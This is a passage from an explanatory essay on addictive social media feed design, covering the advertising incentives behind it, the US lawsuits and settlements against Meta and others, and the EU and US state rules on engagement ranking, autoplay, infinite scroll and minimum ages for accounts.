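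Surveys do not remove the problem, because somebody writes the questions. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Users then appeared to be making a decision that Facebook had largely made already. How to involve the people affected in choosing a system's values is an open problem, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), whose contributors came from universities, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. Companies could start by publishing their systems' aims and letting outsiders test for political bias.

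### Can an advertising company do this alone?

Some of these changes also benefit the companies that make them. Survey-based ranking raised engagement at Meta, and demoting "trashy" videos eventually raised watch time at YouTube. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest, which also depends on advertising, uses signals other than engagement to avoid promoting what its chief executive calls "the car crash we can't look away from". In Lawfare, people who have worked in and studied large platforms argue that companies that want to last cannot pursue engagement alone.

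This evidence comes largely from the companies and their current or former staff, who have more reason to publish successes than failures. It also mainly covers changes that bring people back, which a company could adopt without caring about its users.

The conflict is sharper when people would rather spend less time. Assume again that the average person spends an hour a day on Meta's apps and earns it 16 cents a day. If Nora cuts her use from an hour to forty minutes, Meta loses about 5 cents a day, or a third of what it earns from her. The alternative feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced Facebook use by 0.37 minutes a day, which is 0.6% of an hour. If Meta's revenue fell by the same proportion, it would lose about $1.2 billion a year. Use of X rose slightly with the same feeds, so X might have gained from them.

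An advertising company can therefore probably improve what people see without outside pressure, if it is willing to run long tests. It is much less likely to help them leave the feed. Optional limits that few people find cost it almost nothing, but it could lose money on a stopping point that is on by default, and would lose more the better that stopping point worked.

Competition makes it harder for a platform to serve its users' considered judgement. If Instagram alone stopped its feed at midnight, some users would probably switch to TikTok and sleep no more than before, much as people in the 2020 deactivation experiment moved to other apps. A rule for every platform would remove that risk, but the companies would still lose viewing time when people slept instead.

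## When are companies liable for designs that hold attention?

A company might accept the loss from adding a stopping point to its feed if leaving it out would cost more. In the United States, thousands of young people, parents, school districts and states are trying to impose that cost by suing social media companies, which they claim knowingly designed their apps to hook children.

### Suing over the product

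American law mostly prevents people harmed by a feed from suing the company over the posts in it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. If a stranger libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but not Meta. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said Congress wanted services to be able to remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

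The plaintiffs therefore treat the app's design as the defect. A ladder maker is liable for a fall caused by a weak rung, whatever the buyer was climbing to reach. Similarly, the plaintiffs argue that Meta and YouTube built autoplay and infinite scroll themselves, and are responsible for those features' effects on a child, whichever videos the child sees.

The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). A Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed on a picture. Three young men died in a car that had reached 123 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them sued, claiming the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let the case go ahead because the complaint was about the filter and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

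Feeds are harder to separate from their contents. Endless scrolling would not keep people up at night if the videos were dull, so the videos must be part of the cause. But a design can be at fault without being the only cause. American courts have long held carmakers liable for designs that make injuries worse in a crash, even when a driver caused the crash.

The Ninth Circuit asks what duty the plaintiff says the company broke. If the company could fulfil that duty only by monitoring other people's posts, Section 230 bars the claim. Section 230 would not bar a claim based on a duty to provide parental controls that work, but it would bar one based on a duty to keep videos about extreme diets away from children.

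Many plaintiffs also claim that the companies failed to warn users about the risk of addiction. A court can rule on this claim without deciding how the feed should have worked, but the claim may achieve less, since a warning would not necessarily help anyone stop.

### The Los Angeles trial

The first of the young users' cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, or K.G.M. in court records. According to Techeconomy, she told jurors that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and later developed anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed features including infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok and Snapchat's parent company, Snap, settled with her before the trial.

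On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70%, or $4.2 million, about as much as the company earned in revenue every eleven minutes in 2025. But this was a test case for about 3,300 similar suits waiting in the same California proceeding. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be nearly $20 billion.

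The companies disputed what had caused Kaley's problems. Meta's spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health is complex and cannot be linked to a single app. That is a good reason to doubt simple explanations, but under the law the companies could be liable if their apps' design was a substantial factor in her problems, even if it was not the only cause.

Meta also argued that Kaley had been addicted to what other people posted, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The court had tried to separate the two by repeatedly telling jurors not to consider the content, Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*. On 9 June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm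 "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She made a similar finding about YouTube.

Kuhl's ruling and the verdict concern one person. In a Californian civil trial, nine of the twelve jurors must find the plaintiff's account more likely than not to be true. This is a sensible standard for deciding who should pay for an injury, but scientists would want far stronger evidence before concluding that infinite scroll makes teenagers ill. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have grown up if Instagram had not had infinite scroll. Her case therefore does little to settle whether social media is clinically addictive. The deactivation experiments found small average effects, but this does not show that the jury was wrong, since Kaley may have been one of a minority whom the apps harmed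 badly.

The verdict is better evidence about blame. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing proof of something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for people's safety. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that Kuhl found ample evidence to support them. If the jury was right, the companies kept the designs despite knowing the danger, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody intended the harm.

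Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within a week. An appeals court could overturn the verdict because of Section 230 without disputing that the apps harmed Kaley.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023, alleging that Facebook and Instagram had become a "breeding ground" for child predators, which Meta denied. The jury found the company liable on every count, including wilfully unfair, deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, according to Maruf (2026), in *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million*. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging children's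 mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps.

Kaley had to show that a design had injured her. A deception claim can succeed without proof that an app made any particular child ill, because it depends on comparing what a company knew with what it told the public. Section 230 is also a weaker defence against such a claim, because a company's assurances about safety are its own words. Deception is also a different moral wrong from injury. A manufacturer that hides worrying test results takes away its customers' chance to decide for themselves, which wrongs them even if the product later turns out to be safe.

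In the second part of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers harm to a whole community. He compared the company's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health and to change how its apps work for under-18s in New Mexico. The changes included:

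- a limit of 90 hours' use a month
- no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year, or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on other days
- private accounts by default and hidden like counts
- warnings on the platforms and better checks on users' ages

Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, so a teenager who spent two and a half hours on Instagram every evening would never reach the limit. The notification rule could affect many more people, because it applies however little someone uses the app.

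Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, although the argument that social media is addictive has focused mainly on these features. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm it. This is the competition problem again, since a court can bind only the companies in the case before it. He also wrote that ordering a change to the algorithm "would likely violate the First Amendment and Section 230".

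Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the changes. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the two New Mexico awards total $942 million and Meta's 2025 profit was about $60 billion, so the awards equal less than six days' profit.

### The $17 billion settlement

The largest payment came from a federal case in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine state attorneys general alleged that Meta had illegally collected children's data, designed its platforms to keep children hooked and misled the public about safety, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta faced four of the states at trial in August and was facing a demand for $1.4 trillion.

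On 26 August, during the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The agreement resolved claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other reports give different sums. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, base their figure on court records. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, gives up to $17.1 billion for the 29 states. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) puts all of Meta's August deals, with nearly every state and territory, at up to $18 billion.

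Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, questioned the lawyers about the details of the deal with the 29 states, then approved it on the day it was announced.

The design terms include daily time caps for teenagers and no push notifications during school hours. Both leave the ranking of posts to Meta and don't require anyone to decide which posts are good for a child. A settlement can also include changes that a judge would have no power to impose, if the company agrees to them.

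The $17 billion settlement is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and more than a quarter of its profit for the year. It costs Meta far more than either verdict, but it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing because companies also settle to avoid risk. If Meta had seen only a 2% chance of having to pay the full $1.4 trillion, its expected loss would have been $28 billion, so paying $17 billion would have made sense even if it was almost certain it would win. The states also had reasons to compromise, because they could have lost or spent years defending a verdict on appeal.

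### Cases that ended before a verdict

Other companies and plaintiffs have also avoided trials. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before the trial was due, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had all settled with him. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies.

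A second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in late October. The plaintiffs, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. Both blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled with one plaintiff days before the trial and with the other on 30 October. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled with both on 2 November, ending the trial.

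Courts choose test cases so that both sides can use a few verdicts to estimate what thousands of similar claims might be worth. By early November, the two sides had only Kaley's verdict to use, and her case may not be typical. If companies tend to settle the claims they fear most and plaintiffs drop their weakest ones, the cases that reach a jury will not represent the rest.

### Is ordering posts a protected editorial choice?

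Readers cannot sue a newspaper editor for putting the most gripping story on the front page, or a novelist for ending every chapter on a cliffhanger. A feed also consists of decisions about what to show people and in what order. If those decisions are editorial, Section 230 bars suits over ranking because they treat the company as a publisher, and the First Amendment protects the company from being punished for its editorial judgement.

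This objection is serious, and critics of the companies raise it too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people who welcome the verdicts to consider what they are supporting.

The courts have given different answers, partly because they were deciding different questions.

| Court | Answer so far |
|---|---|
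| Federal trial court in Oakland, 2023 and 2024 | Section 230 bars claims over some features, but most of the litigation can proceed |
| Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, April 2026 | Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Instagram's design and Meta's statements about safety |
| Los Angeles Superior Court, June 2026 | Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment overturns Kaley's verdict |
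| New Mexico trial court, August 2026 | Time limits and warnings are allowed, but an order to change the algorithm would probably break both laws |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Companies cannot appeal before trial just because a judge has rejected their Section 230 defence |

Massachusetts's highest court was the first state high court to decide whether Section 230 bars claims that a company knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts court rules* (2026). It ruled unanimously that the alleged harm came from Meta's own conduct, not from what users had posted. The law professor Eric Goldman objects that the judges interpreted the statute from scratch despite more than a thousand earlier cases about it, and he suspects that they were working towards a result they wanted (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal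 Section 230*, 2026). The court's distinction between a company's conduct and its users' posts is also incomplete, because a newspaper's choice of what to print is its own conduct too.

In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately. She ruled that Section 230 barred claims that endless feeds and ranking for engagement were defects, but she allowed claims about weak parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account. She later let claims about failure to warn of addiction proceed "for now", though she expressed scepticism about them. Kaley's complaint about infinite scroll reached a jury in a state court, but a federal court following the 2023 ruling might have dismissed it.

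The two defences are also hard to combine. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform is expressing itself when it arranges posts according to its own standards. Later that year a federal appeals court concluded in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 does not protect TikTok's recommendations if they are its own speech, because it covers only what other people say. But in 2025 a different appeals court treated Facebook's ranking as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 does protect.

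The Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to how users behave. Engagement ranking comes close to this description, but the company chooses how much weight to give each kind of behaviour. That choice might express a view about which posts are worth seeing, or it might only be an estimate of what will bring people back.

The Ninth Circuit avoided these questions in August. It held that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, so Meta and TikTok would have to wait for a final judgment before appealing. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that smaller services will now have to pay to fight cases that Section 230 should have stopped, and may delete lawful posts or close their forums to avoid the risk. A trial that Meta can easily afford could bankrupt a website run by volunteers. But trial judges can still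 dismiss bad claims at the start, so the ruling matters when a judge wrongly lets one through.

The editorial objection is strongest against liability for ranking, because a court could hardly tell a company how to rank posts without influencing which ones people see. It is much weaker for a notification sent at two in the morning or an account that takes thirty days to delete, since neither expresses much of an opinion. Autoplay and infinite scroll are harder to classify because they favour no post over another but do affect how many posts a person sees. If the California appeals court protected only one of them, it would also have to decide whether an award based on both could stand.

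## What rules do lawmakers set for manipulative and addictive design?

A law can set one rule for every platform in advance, so no company loses users to a rival by obeying it, whereas a lawsuit binds only the companies sued, usually years after the harm. The European Union has gone furthest. It already regulates manipulative interfaces and the risks of recommender systems, and in autumn 2026 its executive, the European Commission, proposed two laws that mention addictive design by name. American states have focused on children's feeds, and Australia has set a minimum age for accounts.

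### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

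Article 25 suits dark patterns better than autoplay, which does not deceive users. The Commission has therefore relied on Articles 34 and 35 in its cases about addictive design. These articles apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The articles do not list forbidden features, so a company may keep infinite scroll if it has assessed the risk properly and deals with it effectively.

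Under Article 38, the same large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. This version need not be a chronological feed. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally or worldwide. It could still keep Nora awake, because it can include videos that millions of people found hard to stop watching.

In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep the feed setting that users choose on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps let people pick a feed without profiling, but returned them to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The court considered this a dark pattern.

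### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission first acted against an addictive feature in 2024. TikTok Lite, a version of the app released in France and Spain, gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Commission opened an investigation, and within months TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok called the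 findings false and meritless and said it would fight them.

In July the Commission made a similar finding about Meta (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In November it accused TikTok of drawing people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026).

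| Date in 2026 | Company | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, add effective breaks and rank less by engagement |
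| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Base recommendations on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

Two other preliminary findings in 2026 concerned children. One was about the protection of minors' accounts on TikTok. The other was that Meta fails to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram (Digital Watch, *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*). Snapchat is also under investigation.

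All these findings are still accusations. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, less than the $17 billion it agreed to pay American states.

The November case closely resembles Nora's. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The Commission concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues saw something similar in some runs, when their automated accounts went back to watching a topic they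 had rejected.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok itself accepted, in its risk assessment for 2025, that watching similar videos repeatedly can affect well-being even if each one is allowed. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its precautions as "medium", partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that removals are the wrong evidence, because they do not show whether someone who has just watched four permitted videos about loneliness will be shown a fifth.

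TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing them with other users could have shown whether the changes worked. But withholding the changes left millions of people without a protection the company thought they might need, and a 16-year-old in the control group later took his own life.

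The Commission's February finding relies on a more doubtful psychological claim. The Commission cites research that constant new rewards put the brain into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. This sounds more like habit than addiction, which roughly fits Gunschera and colleagues' results for TikTok. But Articles 34 and 35 do not require proof of addiction, so the Commission can fault a platform for inadequate precautions without first proving harm.

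Demanding a particular design is harder to justify. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The DSA lets companies choose their own precautions, as long as these work. The Commission may be able to show that Meta's current breaks and time limits fail, but that would not prove that only turning off infinite scroll would work.

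### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Its broad definition of AI includes software that makes recommendations. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that do significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

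These conditions would be hard to meet in Nora's case. A regulator would have to show that ranking by predicted viewing is a purposefully manipulative technique, a point on which philosophers disagree, and that her lost sleep amounts to significant harm. Loneliness is also not obviously one of the listed vulnerabilities.

The ban is easier to apply to designs that target children because it explicitly covers vulnerability due to age. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and hands out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A feed that did the same to ten-year-olds might also be banned. The DSA is more practical against ordinary feeds, though, because the Commission only has to show that a company handled a risk badly.

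### Two proposals that are not yet law

The European Parliament asked for a law against addictive design in December 2023. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that no EU legislative text had previously used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions. The Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on each proposal before it can take effect, and they may change it a great deal.

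The KIDS Act would ban features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks for children, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. It would also stop platforms from recommending posts to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation inspired this recommendation rule.

The rule's effect depends heavily on the word "solely". If a company based 99% of a video's score on predicted engagement and 1% on a survey, it would no longer rely solely on engagement, but children would see almost the same videos. To have much effect, the rule would need to set a minimum weight for the other signals, or regulators would have to test which videos children are shown.

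The Digital Fairness Act would cover adults as well. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that predates the "data and attention economy", according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The new rules would apply to any business that sells to consumers in the EU, so they would cover both Instagram and a language-learning app.

The proposal prohibits interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate people (dark patterns). It also blacklists ten practices, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

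The proposed Digital Fairness Act is less strict about addictive design. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to do so. This rule is in Article 17, which also covers excessive use and recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage it, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The Commission could add other features later.

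The words "reasonably foreseen" address the problem of unintended effects, which troubled the philosophers of manipulation. Perhaps nobody at Nora's company intended to keep lonely people awake. Under Article 17, that would not excuse the company if it could have predicted that a feature would encourage compulsive use.

Article 3 would make clear that consumer law applies to someone who pays nothing. Under the 2005 directive, a practice is unfair roughly when it distorts a consumer's "transactional decision". The new text would say explicitly that continuing to use a service counts as one, although the term suggests a purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see this as clarifying how officials and courts already interpreted the directive. When Nora lets the next video play at midnight, she is making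 a transactional decision, so the company must not influence it unfairly.

A company that left out the off switch would automatically be acting unfairly, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone had suffered, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The post also points to a wider definition of vulnerable consumers, which includes people whose judgement is impaired by a grave "misfortune or circumstance". This might cover Nora if her loneliness were serious enough.

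The rules would apply 12 months after becoming law. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption. If these rules took as long, users would get the off switch in about September 2029.

### Is the law needed, and is it clear?

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Article 25 of the DSA forbids manipulative interfaces, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the consumer directive or data protection law. The companies could reply that the directive fills this gap. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says such design has still spread because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case. With a blacklist,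 they would not have to. The companies' argument is also weaker for autoplay and streaks, since no EU law requires an off switch for them.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive design. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It adds that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

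ITIF is right about the diagnosis, and evidence about individual features is thin. But lawmakers don't need to establish a clinical disorder before they make a consumer rule. People who aren't ill can still have grounds to complain about a subscription that is hard to cancel, or an app that keeps them longer than they planned.

The complaint about books is harder to answer. "Excessive" use could mean more than other people's, more than is healthy, or more than the person wanted. Under the first two definitions, some readers would spend excessive time on a gripping novel. The third matches the economists' distinction between engaging and addictive features. If the law adopted it, regulators could ask companies to test whether a feature kept users on longer than they wanted, and most novels would not count as a problem.

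### Off switch or off by default?

The main dispute about the Digital Fairness Act is over default settings. The Commission's proposal would allow autoplay to be on by default for adults, who could then turn it off, but critics want it to be opt-in.

The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because the change could disrupt business models and spoil consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, accepted that addictive design can harm adults but said that many of them like these features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps.

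Katarina Barley, a social democrat in the European Parliament, replied that it is wrong to shift responsibility onto users. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, expects another "stupid cookie banner", with every app asking people which features they accept. In the Commission's own consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. People who answer consultations tend to care about the subject already, so this figure is weak evidence of what the average Instagram user wants.

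Virkkunen's example is fair but does not transfer easily to feeds, because someone who downloads a Spanish course has chosen the goal that the streak serves, whereas a Snapchat user never set out to send a picture on 400 consecutive days. A law could require streaks to be off unless they count progress towards a goal the user has set, though companies would soon invent goals for users to select.

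The worry about business models deserves less weight. If a company lost money because autoplay was off by default, part of the loss would come from people who wanted autoplay but never turned it back on. The rest would come from people who stopped watching videos they had not meant to watch, and the company has no strong claim to that income.

The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Meta. In July it wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default for all Instagram and Facebook users, but four months later it proposed only an off switch. One possible explanation is that the DSA case follows an investigation of two enormous platforms, while the Digital Fairness Act would also bind small companies that nobody has investigated. Meta may still argue that a design the new law would permit can hardly breach the DSA. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text of the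 new law to make clear that providing a switch is no defence against a charge of manipulation.

### What the evidence on defaults predicts

The best comparison is Meta's experience with like counts, which very few users hid themselves but many left hidden when that was the default. On a platform with 100 million adult users, the same proportions would give:

- off switch: 720,000 people without the feature
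- off by default: 35 million people without the feature

Findings about like counts may not apply to autoplay, and a prominent switch might attract many more people than a setting in a menu. Virkkunen says the switch would have to be very visible. But the gap is nearly fiftyfold, so even a switch that worked ten times as well would reach only about a fifth as many people.

When Meta hid like counts by default, 65% of users brought them back. This matters for the argument about freedom because it shows that a default can still leave a determined majority with what they want. The other 35% were not necessarily all happier without the counts. Some may have missed them but not known how to restore them, just as some people put up with autoplay under a rule that requires only an off switch, because they have never found the setting.

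A default can also fail because companies undermine it. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis studied an American rule that stopped banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers opted in. Banks had a strong motive to get customers to agree and plenty of chances to ask them, and the customers who agreed were often the ones who would pay most in fees. A platform is even better placed to ask, because it could prompt Nora to turn autoplay on just as her video ends. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that business models based on engagement predictably lead to addictive design. If so, companies will work against any rule that reduces viewing time.

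The blacklist might help here. A company could ask Nora once whether she wanted autoplay, but if it kept asking after she refused, that would probably count as a prohibited attempt to change her mind.

Lawmakers could also require people to choose their settings when they first open an app, instead of setting a default. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could work well, because most participants set time limits when a survey guided them through it. But van Sparrentak's warning applies most to this approach. Somebody with 30 apps, each asking about four features, would face 120 questions and would soon tap whatever dismissed them. If every app had to follow a single setting on the phone, they would need to answer only four.

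### Feeds for minors in California and New York

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that require companies to get a parent's consent before showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s. Both laws define these as feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as search results and posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

| | California | New York |
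|---|---|---|
| Notifications barred without a parent's consent | Midnight to 6 a.m., and 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Midnight to 6 a.m., for notifications about the feed |
| Default limit on personalised feeds | One hour a day, which a parent can change | None |
| Start of age checks | 1 January 2027 | 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |

These laws target the ranking, whereas the EU's proposals for adults mainly target the features around it. A 15-year-old in California could still scroll endlessly through posts from accounts they follow, with the next video starting automatically. The laws might still reduce use, as chronological feeds did among the adults in Guess and colleagues' experiment.

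Defining an addictive feed by its use of personal data makes the rule clear, because a regulator doesn't have to decide how much scrolling is excessive. But unless an exception applies, the definition covers a feed that uses a teenager's survey answers to show her fewer videos about dieting. It also leaves out a feed that shows everyone whatever is most gripping overall.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but let its rule on feeds stand. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed about the feeds in September 2025. It reasoned that some ranking systems may express a platform's own message, while others may only respond to what users do. NetChoice had therefore not shown that the law was unconstitutional as a whole, but individual companies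 could still challenge it with evidence about their own systems.

The court did reject a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because the requirement restricted speech based on its content. The New Mexico judge later did almost the reverse, ordering Meta to hide like counts but not ordering changes to its algorithm. American companies and parents therefore can't yet tell which parts of a child's feed a state may regulate.

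### Age limits

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies can face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. Unlike in California and New York, parents cannot give permission for an exception.

That strictness makes sense if Bursztyn and colleagues are right about the collective trap. When parents can consent, a mother who refuses may leave her son as the only one in his class without Instagram, so she gives in, and so do the other parents. A limit without exceptions means that nobody has to be the first to leave. But it also takes the apps away from a 15-year-old who uses them for twenty minutes a day to talk to other people with her illness.

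In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been spare, disused or owned by somebody older. The count does not show how many children opened new accounts, borrowed a parent's or moved to an app the law does not cover. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

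It doesn't show how the law affected sleep or happiness either. Those effects will be hard to measure because the law took effect across the whole country on one day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the apps also changed for the 16-year-olds, whose younger friends were no longer on them.

Other lawmakers have chosen different ages and exceptions. Florida bars under-14s from holding accounts on platforms that have personalised algorithms, features such as infinite scroll, and heavy use by children, defined as at least 10% of daily users under 16 averaging two hours a day or more. In November 2025, a federal appeals court allowed Florida to enforce the law. The same month, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 across the EU, with access from 13 if parents consent.

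To apply a rule only to children, a company has to know which users are children. Keeping out 15-year-olds means checking the ages of many adults, who may have to hand over a document or a photograph of their face. This is partly why EDRi opposes protecting only minors. It argues that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, with extra rules for children only where they are needed. A default that applied to all users would require no age checks.

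### Do these rules override adults' choices?

Most liberal philosophers are wary of legal paternalism (paternalism by the state) towards adults. If Omar likes autoplay, the European Parliament seems to have no business stopping him from using it.

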